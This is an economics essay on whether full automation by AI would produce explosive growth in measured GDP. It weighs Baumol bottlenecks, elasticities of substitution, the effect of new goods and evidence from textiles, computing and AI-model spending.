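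Average growth rates also don't show how growth changes from year to year. In the tenfold example, suppose the quantity of everything else doubles every year. Total output then grows by about 82% in the first year, 69% in the second, 53% in the third and 36% in the fourth. Growth falls below 7% by the seventh year and continues towards zero. The goods in fixed supply, which started at 10% of spending, account for 78% after five years. So with a bottleneck of this size, measured GDP would still grow explosively, but only for about four years.

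If the other goods grew by 20% a year instead, measured growth would never reach 20%, let alone 30%, but output would end up at the same ceiling. People who expect slow growth because of bottlenecks are therefore often also assuming that machines will take over gradually.

The ceiling is higher if people can move into the bottleneck sector, as when former accountants become nurses. The supply of some other things, such as famous bays, can't be increased this way. Suppose 10% of workers do jobs that only people can do, and automation frees all the others to join them. The supply of this work rises tenfold, which raises the ceiling from tenfold to 100-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu's 100-fold jump relies on this movement of workers, which can happen only once because afterwards there are no more workers to move.

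### Refrigerators and transistors

An economist who reviewed Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth applied the bottleneck argument to consumer demand rather than production. When refrigerators get cheaper, people still buy just one and spend the savings on a vacation, surgery or a class. If productivity grows by 50% a year in one product and 10% in another, and people want some of both, spending shifts towards the slower product and average growth falls towards 10%. Unless AI improves every product equally fast, average growth will eventually approach the rate of the slowest-improving products.

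The reviewer put the chance of explosive growth in world output at about zero, even if AI could replace people in every task, but gave explosive growth in productivity a chance of about 20%. Part of the reason was that people who got richer by 10% a year might work 15 hours a week or retire at 35, so output would rise less than productivity. This is a good argument about an economy that still needs workers, but it is much weaker once machines do the work, because output then depends less on how many hours people work.

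An estimate of zero is hard to reconcile with what the reviewer conceded. Billions of people are still poor enough to want more ordinary goods. People might never tire of better health, and new products could keep growth high for a while. Average growth can't be lower than the growth of the slowest product, so it would stay at 20% or more if AI improved everything by at least 20% a year. The reviewer was even open to productivity leveling off at 100 or 1,000 times today's level. Even a 100-fold increase would take more than 17 years at 30% a year. The reviewer thought getting there might take decades or centuries, but the argument about refrigerators doesn't show that it would have to take that long.

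John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, argues more broadly that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has revolutionized least. Transistors are the usual example. At 1960 prices, the transistors in a single phone would be worth a fortune, and real GDP would have grown astronomically since then. At today's prices, transistors are worth almost nothing, so the growth in their number adds little to real GDP. By official figures, US real GDP rose only about sixfold in the six decades after 1960. On this view, GDP growth could look smooth even after a huge jump in AI, as long as AI left something untouched.

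The main reply is that the US accounts are chain-weighted, so growth in 1970 depends on what people were spending on transistors around 1970. In the tenfold example, after ten years of doubling, there are 1,024 times as many machine-made goods and no more of the goods in fixed supply. Output has grown about 920-fold at the first year's prices, by less than 1% at the last year's prices, and roughly tenfold with chain-weighting.

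Chain-weighting therefore weights each advance by its importance to buyers at the time. If transistors held a constant 1% of spending while their quantity grew by 40% a year, they would add 0.4 percentage points to growth every year, no matter how cheap they became. A much cheaper way of making fax machines would add almost nothing, which seems right because few people still buy them.

This reply doesn't refute a narrower version of Wentworth's claim. If e is below one, a revolutionized good's weight in GDP shrinks as the good becomes abundant, so a later growth rate is weak evidence of whether the revolution happened. But GDP would still record the initial jump if the revolutionized goods made up much of spending when it began. In the tenfold example they made up 90% of spending, and growth in the first year was 82%. If they had made up 10%, total output could never have risen by more than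 about 11%.

### What would stay scarce after full automation

Jones and Tonetti suggest several jobs that people may go on doing for decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, teaching kindergarten, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sports. Full automation would remove the electrician from this list straight away, since nobody cares who does the wiring. The other jobs would stay human only if people wanted a human to do them. The goods that could remain scarce even then include:

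- Natural resources such as land, metals and energy. Machines can extract more and waste less, but the Earth has only so much.
- Beaches and other desirable places. Robots could build taller houses by the sea, or even new coastline, but they could not give everyone the best view of the same bay.
- Historical artifacts. A perfect copy of a Rembrandt is still not the one Rembrandt painted.
- Fast transport routes. Building more vehicles does not bring two cities closer together, and only so many vehicles can take the direct route at once.
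- Governance. Courts and legislatures need time to hear arguments and reach agreement, and people may refuse to hand these decisions to machines.
- Human contact. There are only so many people, and each has only 24 hours a day to give.

A good on this list can hold measured growth down only if people spend a lot on it and would not accept a substitute. People probably spend too little on historical artifacts for them to have this effect. GDP also excludes most of that spending, because selling an old painting produces nothing new except the dealer's service. It excludes land sales for the same reason, but it does count the rent on a beach house, including the part people pay for the location.

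Natural resources are more important, because everything physical requires them. If their supply were completely fixed, the ceiling would be 20-fold, assuming e = 0.5 and the 5% share of income that Trammell and Korinek give them. But people could capture far more sunlight and recycle most metals, so resources seem more likely to limit how long an explosion lasts than to prevent it from starting.

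Substitutes may also improve. Baumol's best-known example of a slow sector was the string quartet, which needs as many players and as much time as it did two centuries ago. He later acknowledged that mass media had created close substitutes for live performance. The more people spend on a bottleneck, the more an inventor can earn by developing a substitute for it. An elasticity of substitution estimated from today's goods could therefore be too low for a world with far more research. It could also be too high if people came to want things like original paintings or the best beaches because others could not have them.

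Human contact is perhaps the most serious remaining candidate for a bottleneck, because care, teaching and hospitality already employ many people and could employ many more. Whether people would keep paying humans for this work depends on demand, which the production models above do not cover. As Trammell argues, new goods could also create slow-growing sectors, even if machines made everything.

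### Whether automation could outrun the bottlenecks

Bottlenecks might matter little if automation proceeded fast enough. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a simulation model built to study this. People in the model invest in computing power and research. More computing power lets AI systems do more tasks and supplies more digital workers to do them, and the resulting output funds further investment. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6 in the default settings.

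In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in the model can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires automating about 50% to 70% of tasks. They had expected Baumol effects to be a larger obstacle, but found that even much stricter bottlenecks usually failed to prevent a large acceleration. Jones, by contrast, argues that growth will not accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

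Most of this disagreement is probably about the speed of automation. In the formula from Aghion and colleagues, growth equals the yearly rate of automation divided by 1 − e, where e is the elasticity. If AI took five years to automate the first 30% of tasks, it would automate about 7% of the remaining tasks each year. That alone would produce growth of roughly 18% with an elasticity of 0.6, or about 10% with Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3. On their path based on the private sector, automation starts at only 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year, which gives growth of about 2.4%. In these examples, the rate of automation changes growth by a factor of four, compared with less than two for the elasticity.

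Potlogea and Ho also tested three changes to the model that could slow growth. They made investors uncertain about how far automation could go, let AI developers capture only part of the benefits of their research, and prevented workers from moving to other tasks. With all three changes, growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

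The model is too aggressive in other respects. Its default settings give growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The same settings imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. The model also assumes that AI without a body can do every kind of human work, so nobody has to build robots. But it leaves out technological progress outside AI, which would make growth faster. Epoch AI warns against treating the results as precise predictions.

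A more important omission for measured GDP is on the demand side. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), acknowledges that the model has no income effects and no rich pattern of substitution between consumer goods. Users can add a factor that nobody can accumulate, such as land, and see how much it slows production, but they cannot see what would happen if people became rich and spent most of their income on beach houses and human company. GATE is therefore good evidence that bottlenecks between tasks need not prevent rapid growth, but it provides little evidence about bottlenecks between finished goods.

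In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. For example, better software might help design better chips, which would then run more software. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years, meaning that growth accelerates without limit.

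Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if automation advances fast enough. That condition matters a great deal, because Jones and Tonetti's slow path comes from assuming that automation does not. Still, a feedback loop could speed up automation, and past rates come from a period when people did nearly all the research.

Faster research removes a bottleneck only if it can increase the supply of the scarce input or provide a substitute. It could do both for most human labor, and probably for energy and metals. But the supply of original Rembrandts is fixed, and patients might still prefer a nurse's company to a robot's.

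## The case that new goods would decide the figure, even after full automation

Trammell argues that measured growth could stay low even if machines could supply everything people wanted. Machines able to make every existing good would probably also make goods that nobody has thought of yet. If people moved most of their spending to these new goods, and output of them grew slowly, measured growth would be slow too, however fast output of everything else grew. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell called this "Baumol after full automation".

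New goods could also raise the average if their output grows fast while people are spending heavily on them, and they can keep it high after people want no more of the older goods.

### A new good that brings growth down to 1.5%

Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, works through an example with only two goods. Each person's wellbeing is

log(x₁) + x₂

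where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of the two goods that the person consumes. Another unit of good 1 is worth 1/x₁, so each unit adds less than the one before. Another unit of good 2 always adds 1.

At first only good 1 exists. Its output grows by 2% a year, and so does GDP. Once everyone has one unit of it, a breakthrough fully automates production and also makes good 2 possible. The two goods cost the same to make, and for the next 14 years the economy's capacity to make either of them grows by 30% a year. A second unit of good 1 would be worth less than a unit of good 2, so all the extra capacity goes into good 2. With continuous compounding, each person ends up with about 66 units of good 2 and still one of good 1. GDP grows by 30% a year during those 14 years.

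Then the capacity to make good 2 stops growing, while the capacity to make good 1 starts doubling every year. People take all the extra units of good 1, but each doubling halves what another unit is worth to them. Its price therefore halves as its quantity doubles, and its share of spending stays at 1/67. GDP growth is now

(1/67 × 100%) + (66/67 × 0%) = 1.5%

which is slower than before automation. If nobody had invented good 2, growth would have been 2%, then 30%, then 100% from that point on. Yet people are far better off with good 2. After the 14 years of fast growth their wellbeing is about 66 on the scale of the formula, and without good 2 it would have been about 4.

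Good 2 arrives at a price just high enough that nobody buys any at first, so the common criticism of GDP, that statisticians miss the benefit of a new good's first appearance, does not apply here.

In this example, GDP growth is always one sixty-seventh of the growth of good 1, so if good 1 accelerated, GDP would too. Trammell gets a stronger result by capping the wellbeing people can get from good 1. GDP growth then falls to zero even if the output of good 1 grows without limit.

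The example conflicts less with the forecast of explosive growth than one might think from the 1.5% figure. GDP rises 67-fold in the 14 years before growth slows, so the statistics would have shown explosive growth during that period. The slowdown also comes from an assumption that Trammell does not try to justify, namely that the economy can double its output of good 1 every year but cannot increase its output of good 2 at all.

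### String quartets and the order of events

Trammell and Jones (2026) give a milder example in *When GDP Misleads*. An economy produces only food, and its productivity in making food grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, where productivity grows by only 1% a year. Each good can add only so much to a person's wellbeing. As food becomes abundant, more of it adds less and less, so people shift their spending towards quartets, and GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%.

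Growth of 5% a year multiplies GDP by about 130 over a century, while growth of 1% multiplies it by 2.7. A country that never invented the quartet would therefore end up with a much higher GDP than one that did, even though its people would be worse off.

Trammell then imagines taking the quartets away. Their disappearance counts as a fall in output, so GDP drops further. People now have the same food they would have had if nobody had ever played a quartet, but measured GDP is lower. Real GDP therefore depends on how an economy reached its current output as well as on the output itself.

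This happens because tastes are not homothetic, meaning that multiplying two options by the same number can reverse a person's choice between them. Trammell and Jones show why a ceiling on the benefit from each good makes tastes non-homothetic. Suppose that food and music can each add at most 1 to a person's wellbeing. Most people would choose a full plate of food over a crumb of food and one bar of music. But if both options are multiplied by a million, the plates of food still add at most 1, while the crumbs and bars of music together add nearly 2, so people switch to the second option.

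The wellbeing formula from the two-good example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose people start with one unit of each good. The capacity to make good 1 then rises tenfold, the capacity to make good 2 rises fivefold, and people end up with two units of good 1 and nine of good 2. If good 1 improves first, it takes half of all spending while it is improving, and chain-weighted GDP rises 10.6-fold over the whole period. If good 2 improves first, good 1 takes only a tenth of spending by the time it improves, and GDP rises 4.2-fold, even though the starting and finishing quantities are the same. When good 1 improves first, GDP grows by more than the quantity of either good.

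In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell applied this to the United States. He imagined a second country that matches it atom for atom in 1950 and again in 2025, but where the iPhone came out in 1971 and the microwave in 2006. Unless everyone has the same unchanging, homothetic tastes, growth between those two years could come out at any figure, depending on the history in between, even with perfect measurement. Trammell concluded that real GDP is not really a quantity. Ho, who was interviewing him, objected that physicists call work a quantity even though it depends on the path taken.

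Ho is probably right that this is a matter of terminology. In practice, nobody can work out future GDP just from a list of what robots will eventually make, because GDP also depends on the order in which they learn to make it. Some possible history could produce any given figure, but the figures from the likely histories may not differ much, and Trammell does not estimate how much they do.

Some evidence suggests that new goods have mattered a great deal in the past. In the talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society whose only good is horses. Its members would like more horses, but no number of them would make life as good as it is for a middle-class American. Yet any index that doubles whenever the number of horses doubles would rank the horse society ahead if it had enough horses. A new good raises the ceiling on wellbeing only if it does something the old ones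 could not. A loaf of bread twice the usual size does not raise it, since people could already buy two loaves.

Trammell and Jones try to measure the rise in the ceiling from what people will pay to avoid a small risk of death. In their theory,

growth of lifetime wellbeing = growth of the value people put on their lives + impatience − interest rate

For the United States, this suggests that lifetime wellbeing has risen more than fivefold since 1940, while a standard calculation from consumption gives roughly a doubling. The gap could be the contribution of new and better goods. But the result is sensitive to its assumptions. In one version, wellbeing has fallen by 0.5% a year since 1980, which is hard to believe. Trammell and Jones also warn that using an interest rate four percentage points above the Treasury bill rate would make wellbeing appear to have fallen by more than half since 1940.

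### Every good becomes free and growth stays constant

It seems unlikely that the output of quartet performances would grow slowly forever in an economy full of self-reproducing machines. Trammell's 2026 essay therefore includes a model in which the output of every good eventually becomes infinite.

The goods form an endless sequence, and each becomes free at its own date. If a good will become free after a time i, each unit of it costs i to make. A good that is half a unit of time away costs 0.5, and one that is a tenth away costs 0.1. Each good can add at most 1 to a person's wellbeing, and people have a fixed budget to divide among the goods that are not yet free. With the budget that Trammell chooses, they buy only goods that will become free within the next unit of time, because anything further off is still too expensive. For those goods,

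quantity = −log(i)

spending weight = −4i log(i)

growth rate = −1/(i log(i))

Multiplying the weight by the growth rate gives exactly 4 for every good.

| Time until the good is free | Quantity | Spending weight | Growth rate | Weight × growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 10.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.39 | 2.9 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.92 | 4.3 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.18 | 21.7 | 4 |

When people have only just started to buy a good, its output grows fast from almost nothing, but it has little weight in GDP growth because they spend little on it. Later, they spend a lot on it and its output grows more slowly. Just before the good becomes free, its output explodes, but by then people spend almost nothing on it. Each good's contribution to average growth stays the same throughout, so GDP growth is constant even though the output of one good after another goes to infinity.

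Trammell compares this to books. Anyone with a browser can open as many free copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, so in a sense the supply of old stories has already exploded. But readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

Growth in this model is 4, or 400%, per unit of model time, but the model does not specify how long a unit is. GDP would grow by 2% a year if a unit were 200 years and by 400% a year if it were one year. The model therefore shows that measured growth can be constant while the output of every good grows explosively, but not that measured growth would be low.

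The model gives a reason to expect faster growth after automation. If goods became free ten times as quickly, with everything else in the model unchanged, measured growth would be ten times as high. General-purpose machines would probably speed up the whole sequence, since they could invent goods as well as manufacture them. Trammell mostly applies the model to the past. He guesses that something like it helps to explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady since population growth stopped being its main source.

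### New goods can also keep growth up

Suppose that people already have all they want of every existing good, so output of those goods no longer grows. Then a new good appears and accounts for 10% of spending for ten years, while each year its output grows by 50% and its price falls by a third. During that decade it adds five percentage points a year to GDP growth. After that everyone has enough of it, its price keeps falling until it accounts for almost no spending, and another new good goes through the same cycle.

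After a century and ten such goods, real GDP has risen about 130-fold. Without them it would not have grown at all. The number of goods has increased steadily, by one a decade, but GDP has grown exponentially because each new good raises it by a percentage of its level at the time. Explosive growth would require much more. To add 30 percentage points to annual growth, a good with 10% of spending would have to quadruple its output every year, or fast-growing goods with a combined 60% of spending would have to increase their output by 50% a year.

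Horii (2023), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, turns this kind of calculation into a general theory. In Horii's economy the population is constant, and the same number of new goods arrives every year. The quantity, quality and variety of goods never grow exponentially. Measured GDP can still grow at a constant rate forever if three conditions hold:

- New goods keep arriving.
- Each good gets cheaper, relative to newer goods, as it ages.
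- People spend little enough on very old goods.

The growth rate is then the average rate at which goods get cheaper relative to the newest good, with goods of each age weighted by their share of spending.

Suppose that every good stays on the market for 20 years, that people spend equally on goods of every age, and that a good's price relative to the newest one halves over its life. Buyers then get twice as much of each good at the end of its life as at the start, so GDP doubles every 20 years, growing 3.5% a year. But the shops would sell the same number of goods, in the same quantities, in any year, and only the goods themselves would differ.

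In Horii's formula, growth depends on how quickly goods go through their life cycle, not on how many new goods arrive each year. If twice as many arrived each year, the gains from falling prices would double, but so would the total spending over which they are averaged. If machines compressed the same 20-year cycle into two years, GDP would double every two years, or grow by about 41% a year. This would be explosive growth by the usual definition, even though no good's output would grow exponentially in the long run.

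The third condition can fail. If people kept spending heavily on very old goods whose output had stopped growing, these goods would grow in number and take a rising share of total spending. Measured growth would then fall to zero, even if new goods kept arriving as fast as before. Horii's theory therefore does not guarantee growth, but in it satiation with individual goods helps to sustain growth, because new goods get enough weight only if people lose interest in spending on old ones.

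Horii argues that growth of this kind is not a statistical illusion and that the official figure probably understates the gains. If there is a limit to what people can get out of the goods available 200 years ago, no income at that time could have bought a life as good as today's.

New goods could also stop human services from becoming the bottleneck. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell imagined an economist in Mongolia in 1400 predicting the effects of automation. Looking at the goods of the time, the economist might have expected people to get all the yogurt, yurts and horse transport they could use, and to spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented many other machine-made things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell's best guess is that the same will happen again, though he thinks it could go either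 way.

Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind who took part in the same conversation, agreed that new machine-made goods could prevent satiation. They would leave human services with a negligible share only if the variety of machine-made goods grew fast enough and the variety of human services stayed roughly the same. Imas stressed that economists lack the demand data to say whether that will happen.

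A new use can restore the value of something that was becoming cheap, as has happened with computing. Trammell suggested that Moore's law, the long-running rise in the power of computer chips, could be described pessimistically as the value of computation halving every 18 months because people run out of good uses for it that quickly. But Patel pointed out that renting an H100, a chip widely used for AI, costs more now than it did three years ago, even though newer chips are better and the world has far more computing power. Better AI models gave people more valuable things to do with the chip.

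The Mongolian example is a good reply to anyone who expects singers or nurses to absorb all spending, but it is much weaker support for explosive growth. Most of those new goods appeared while measured growth was a few percent a year or less, so variety can increase rapidly even when growth is slow.

### Whether machines could multiply the new goods

Whether a new good raises or lowers growth depends on how fast its output grows once it has a large share of spending. Suppose that the output of old goods doubles every year and a new good takes 80% of spending. GDP grows by 24% a year if the new good's output grows by 5%, and by 60% if it grows by 50%.

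There is strong reason to expect the output of new goods to grow fast when machines can reproduce themselves. If each good, old or new, takes a fixed amount of machine time to make, relative prices never change, and real GDP doubles whenever the machine time available for final goods doubles. This holds even if the mix of goods people buy changes as they get richer and they keep dropping old goods for new ones, as long as they still want enough goods to use all the machine time.

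New goods can therefore cancel out an explosion in the number of machines only if they take more and more machine time per unit. Trammell's examples include no reason why they would. In the two-good example, if good 1 doubled because there were twice as many machines, the machine time needed for each unit of good 2 would have to double every year. If good 1 doubled because of better methods of making it, the machines would have stopped multiplying. Trammell and Jones assume that a fixed supply of labor produces both food and quartets. If a stock of machines that doubled every year replaced that labor, GDP would grow by more than 100% a year even after the quartets arrived.

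Trammell offers some reasons why new goods might grow slowly. One is that research has to be spread over more goods. If a fixed group of researchers could raise productivity by 5% a year in a single good, it might manage only 1% a year in each of five. This may well have happened in the past, but an automated economy could multiply its researchers too. Even if research were spread thinly, only the improvement in methods would slow, and output could still grow with the number of machines.

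Another reason is that producers learn by doing. They make a new good in small quantities at first, so they get little practice and improve slowly. This seems unlikely to reduce GDP much, because people usually spend little on a good while producers are making little of it, and once people want to spend a lot on it, producers get plenty of practice.

A more serious possibility is that some new goods need many steps that have to happen in order. In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell imagined an advanced product of this kind, something like a nanobot, that no quantity of older goods could replace. Extra machines could run more production lines side by side, but they could not make one line finish sooner. This delay would mostly postpone growth, because output would multiply once the first lines finished. Growth would stay low for long only if new products with new delays kept arriving and kept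 taking most of people's spending. New goods could also need some natural resource that machines cannot multiply, but then the resource would be the bottleneck, as it could be for old goods.

New goods could plausibly make measured growth disappointing for some years, but they are a weak reason to expect it to stay near today's rate permanently. Similarly, Trammell told Epoch AI that it would be "pretty weird" if new goods held growth as low as it is now indefinitely, but that it was not crazy to think the figures might be unimpressive for a while as the world started to look remarkably different.

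### A dispute over whether this is ordinary Baumol

In the comments on Trammell's 2025 post, Jess Riedel argued that the two-good example has little to do with new goods or automation. Suppose good 2 had always been available, but people did not want any until they had enough of good 1. As they got richer, they would start buying it, spending would shift towards it, and growth would fall in the same way. The slowdown comes from people's tastes and from slow productivity growth in good 2, as in any other case of the Baumol effect.

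Riedel concluded that the past is a reasonable guide to the future. People have been getting richer for a long time without tastes of this kind stopping growth, and there is no particular reason for that to change just as full automation arrives. Riedel also expected rapid growth as long as some people had ambitions without a natural limit, such as exploring other galaxies or building computers the size of planets.

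Trammell was happy to call this a Baumol effect, but thought the usual argument misses that it can occur even when machines can make everything. People who raise the Baumol effect usually have in mind a good that only humans can make, and others reply that no such good seems important enough. That reply doesn't apply to Trammell's example, which has no such good.

Trammell also disagreed about timing. The technology that automates existing production would probably also make possible products that people were not otherwise on course to make. Progress would then change speed and direction together, so a shift in spending at that moment would not be a coincidence. Besides, at 30% growth the economy would soon be thousands of times larger, and the turning point would only have to lie somewhere in that range. Riedel doubted that many products depend on full automation, since people could presumably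 have learned to make most of them eventually. Trammell then retitled the post to make clear that the argument is about automation combined with new goods.

Riedel seems right about the mechanism. New goods, like old ones, can hold down GDP growth only if their output grows slowly and they take a large share of spending. But they add uncertainty, because nobody can rule out a future bottleneck by checking what people buy today. Trammell accepted that this uncertainty runs in both directions. He said he would be surprised if new goods alone outweighed the direct effect of faster production, and that they could just as well strengthen it.

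### Even odds of explosive growth

In August 2026 Trammell put rough numbers on all this, after warning that he is better at generating insights than at weighing them up. He gives about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources or the human touch, will permanently limit GDP before its growth rate has risen more than tenfold. In the other two-thirds of cases, machines can make everything, or at least good enough substitutes for whatever they cannot make. Trammell thinks that growth would still peak at no more than ten times today's rate in a quarter of those cases. Adding the two together gives

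1/3 + (1/4 × 2/3) = 1/2

His median forecast is therefore that growth peaks at about ten times today's rate, or roughly 30% a year. That is the usual threshold for explosive growth, so his forecast implies about even odds that measured growth would ever exceed it.

In another quarter of the fully automated cases, or one-sixth of all cases, growth would peak at more than a trillion times today's rate. This sounds less extreme as a doubling time. GDP would double about every ten days, roughly 90 times as fast as at the median.

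Trammell points out that most of the permanent bottlenecks he has in mind would exist only because people valued the scarce thing. A government could remove some of them by banning human labor and beach rentals, just as the country with string quartets could restore its 5% growth by banning quartets. GDP growth would become explosive again, but people would be worse off.

Trammell gives no separate probability for new goods. Cases where they hold growth down fall within the one-sixth in which machines can make everything and growth still peaks at ten times today's rate or less. That one-sixth also includes any other reason for slow growth in a fully automated economy. So by his numbers, something in fixed supply is at least twice as likely as new goods to keep measured growth from exploding, although he thinks new goods are the bottleneck economists most often overlook.

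## Whether people would keep spending on what machines make

Trammell's odds, like every other forecast of measured growth, depend on how people would spend their money once machine-made goods became cheap. The result depends on whether the elasticity of substitution between these goods and the goods machines could not multiply is above or below one. Nobody has estimated that elasticity directly, because every good on sale today needs some human labor in its supply chain. But economists have a lot of evidence about what happened when particular goods became cheap.

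### From prices to spending shares

Much of the evidence concerns the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases of a good rise when its price falls by 1% and nothing else changes. With an elasticity of 1.5, a 1% fall in price raises spending on the good by about 0.5%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same fall lowers spending by about 0.5%. Economists call demand elastic in the first case and inelastic in the second.

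Price elasticity is not quite the same as the elasticity of substitution, e. When a good gets cheaper, people switch to it from other goods, but they also have more money left over, some of which they spend on the same good. With two groups of goods,

price elasticity = (1 − s) × e + s × income elasticity

Here s is the good's share of spending, and its income elasticity is the percentage by which purchases rise when income rises by 1%. For a good that accounts for 2% of spending, the second term hardly matters, so the price elasticity is almost equal to e. For a group of goods that accounts for half of all spending, an e of 0.5 and an income elasticity of 1 give a price elasticity of 0.75.

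If tastes are homothetic, the income elasticity is one, and the other two elasticities are on the same side of one. Otherwise they can be on opposite sides. Machine-made goods could then gain spending share with e slightly below one if they were mostly luxuries, and lose share with e above one if they were mostly necessities.

The elasticity also depends on which goods are compared. Drivers switch easily between two brands of car, but cars are no substitute for food. For GDP after full automation, the relevant comparison is between what machines can multiply and what they can't. Official statistics don't divide spending this way. They separate goods from services, and robots might one day provide some services, such as haircuts.

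### Cloth, steel and cars

The economist James Bessen used two centuries of data to study employment in the US textile, steel and car industries. In each industry, employment grew for a long time while machines made workers more productive, then shrank as productivity kept rising. Bessen attributes this to demand that was elastic at first and inelastic later. When cloth was expensive, most people owned few clothes, so each fall in price led them to buy a lot more. Once they had plenty of clothes, cheaper cloth mostly saved them money.

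Employment is a reasonable stand-in for spending here. If the price of cloth falls in line with the labor needed to make it, the industry needs more workers only when the amount sold grows faster than the price falls. That is also when spending on cloth rises relative to wages.

Demand can behave this way without any change in tastes. Suppose a household buys 10 − p yards of cloth a year when the price is p dollars a yard:

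| Price per yard | Yards bought | Total spending | Price elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | 1 | $9 | 9 |
| $7 | 3 | $21 | 2.3 |
| $5 | 5 | $25 | 1 |
| $3 | 7 | $21 | 0.4 |
| $1 | 9 | $9 | 0.1 |

Trammell, citing Bessen, said in the Epoch AI interview that as the price of a good falls, spending on it rises to a peak and then drops back to where it started. When asked how large this hump typically is, Trammell had no figures and suggested looking at the histories of individual goods.

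If most goods follow this path, elastic demand for a new machine-made product is poor evidence about long-run demand, because early demand for cloth was elastic too. But Bessen's histories are also limited evidence for bottlenecks, because people who had enough cloth spent some of their savings on cars, which factories also made. Satiation with one machine-made good lowers the share of spending on all machine-made goods only if people shift their spending to things machines don't make, and new varieties of machine-made goods could prevent that.

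### Goods, services and 89 kinds of consumption

Research on structural change, the long shift of economies from farming to manufacturing to services, compares much broader groups and generally finds that goods and services are complements. Using postwar US data, Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi estimated an elasticity of about 0.85 when they classified spending by the finished product people bought, and close to zero when they traced each purchase back to the industries that contributed to it.

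The higher estimate is more relevant because GDP growth weights final products by what people spend on them. That estimate is below one, but it would barely restrain growth. If goods in fixed supply start at 10% of spending, Jones and Tonetti's formula for the ceiling on total output allows output to rise about 460,000-fold with an elasticity of 0.85, compared with 2.7-fold with an elasticity of 0.3.

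Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri separated the effect of prices from the effect of income, using household data from the United States and India and national data from 39 countries. They too found an elasticity below one, but they attributed most of the shift between sectors to rising incomes. If people moved from goods to services mainly because they got richer, becoming hundreds of times richer could bring much larger shifts than changes in relative prices alone would suggest.

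In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus tested whether spending moves towards the goods that get cheaper fastest. He points out that if it did, the Baumol effect would run in reverse, and fast-growing sectors would come to dominate the economy and raise average growth. He calls this possibility "Baumol's cost euphoria".

Nordhaus compared changes in spending and price across 89 categories of US consumption since 1929. The share of spending tended to fall slightly in the categories whose prices fell fastest, as it would if demand were inelastic. But these shifts slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

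Information technology was a partial exception. Nordhaus looked separately at six categories, including telephones, internet services and information equipment. Their prices fell steadily, and their combined share of spending rose in every period studied. Within the group, though, he found no consistent pattern of elastic demand.

The test assumes that technology caused the price changes, and that the goods people want more of as they get richer were neither more nor less likely than others to become cheap. Food probably violates the second assumption. It became much cheaper as people got richer, and richer people spend a smaller share of their income on food whatever its price. A simple comparison of prices and spending would wrongly attribute some of the decline in food's share to inelastic demand.

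A more basic problem is that these studies divide the economy into goods and services, which is the wrong division for studying full automation. Services have grown slowly largely because they need people's time. If machines could do accounting, cleaning and most medicine, those services would grow quickly too. The low elasticity of substitution between today's goods and services would do little to hold down growth if machines were multiplying the output of both.

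### Computing's falling share

Computers are the closest precedent for machines that multiply explosively. According to Jones and Tonetti, computers' share of US private business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. They conclude that this is what we should expect if the elasticity is below one.

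The fall in computers' share is in the direction the model predicts, but its size suggests an elasticity much closer to one than the model's 0.3. A drop from 4.3% to 3.0% means that spending on computers relative to everything else fell by about 31%. This would imply an elasticity of 0.86 if the relative quantity of computing had risen only tenfold since 2000, and 0.95 if it had risen a thousandfold.

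Jones and Tonetti could reply that new uses for computers kept the share up, and that demand would have been much less elastic without them. They would probably be right, but new uses would presumably keep appearing in an automated economy too, so a forecast of spending should include them. The figure of 0.3 may describe how tasks fit together at a given moment but be a poor guide to how spending on computing changes over decades.

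Their chart also measures the income businesses earn from the computers they own, not consumer spending. It leaves out, for example, the phones that households buy. A falling share of business income is consistent with a rising share of household spending.

### What people spend on AI models

Spending on AI services, a more recent example, has grown extremely fast. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, study OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to AI models from many companies. The models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and developers pay by the token. Between February 2024 and October 2026, traffic on OpenRouter rose from 12 billion tokens a week to 164 trillion.

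Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of AI services, adjusted for the quality of the models, falls by about 70% a year. The platform's total revenue grows about 12-fold during a typical leading model's first year on sale. If revenue rises 12-fold while the price falls by 70%, the quality-adjusted quantity rises 40-fold. If the fall in price were the only cause of that rise, the elasticity would be about 3, far above the threshold of one.

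The totals do not reveal the elasticity, because demand was also changing for reasons other than price. If the true elasticity was only 0.5, the 70% fall in price would by itself have raised use 1.8-fold and cut spending by 45%. Spending would still have grown as much as it did if new customers, new applications and better models had raised demand enough to multiply spending about 22-fold.

Adjusting prices for quality doesn't solve this problem. The adjustment treats a better model as a larger amount of an older one, but no number of models that can't write a working program can replace one that can. Better models create demand for work that nobody could previously buy at any price. So estimates of quality-adjusted AI output, including the growth of nearly 2,300% a year reported in the newsletter Import AI, can't show on their own that demand is elastic.

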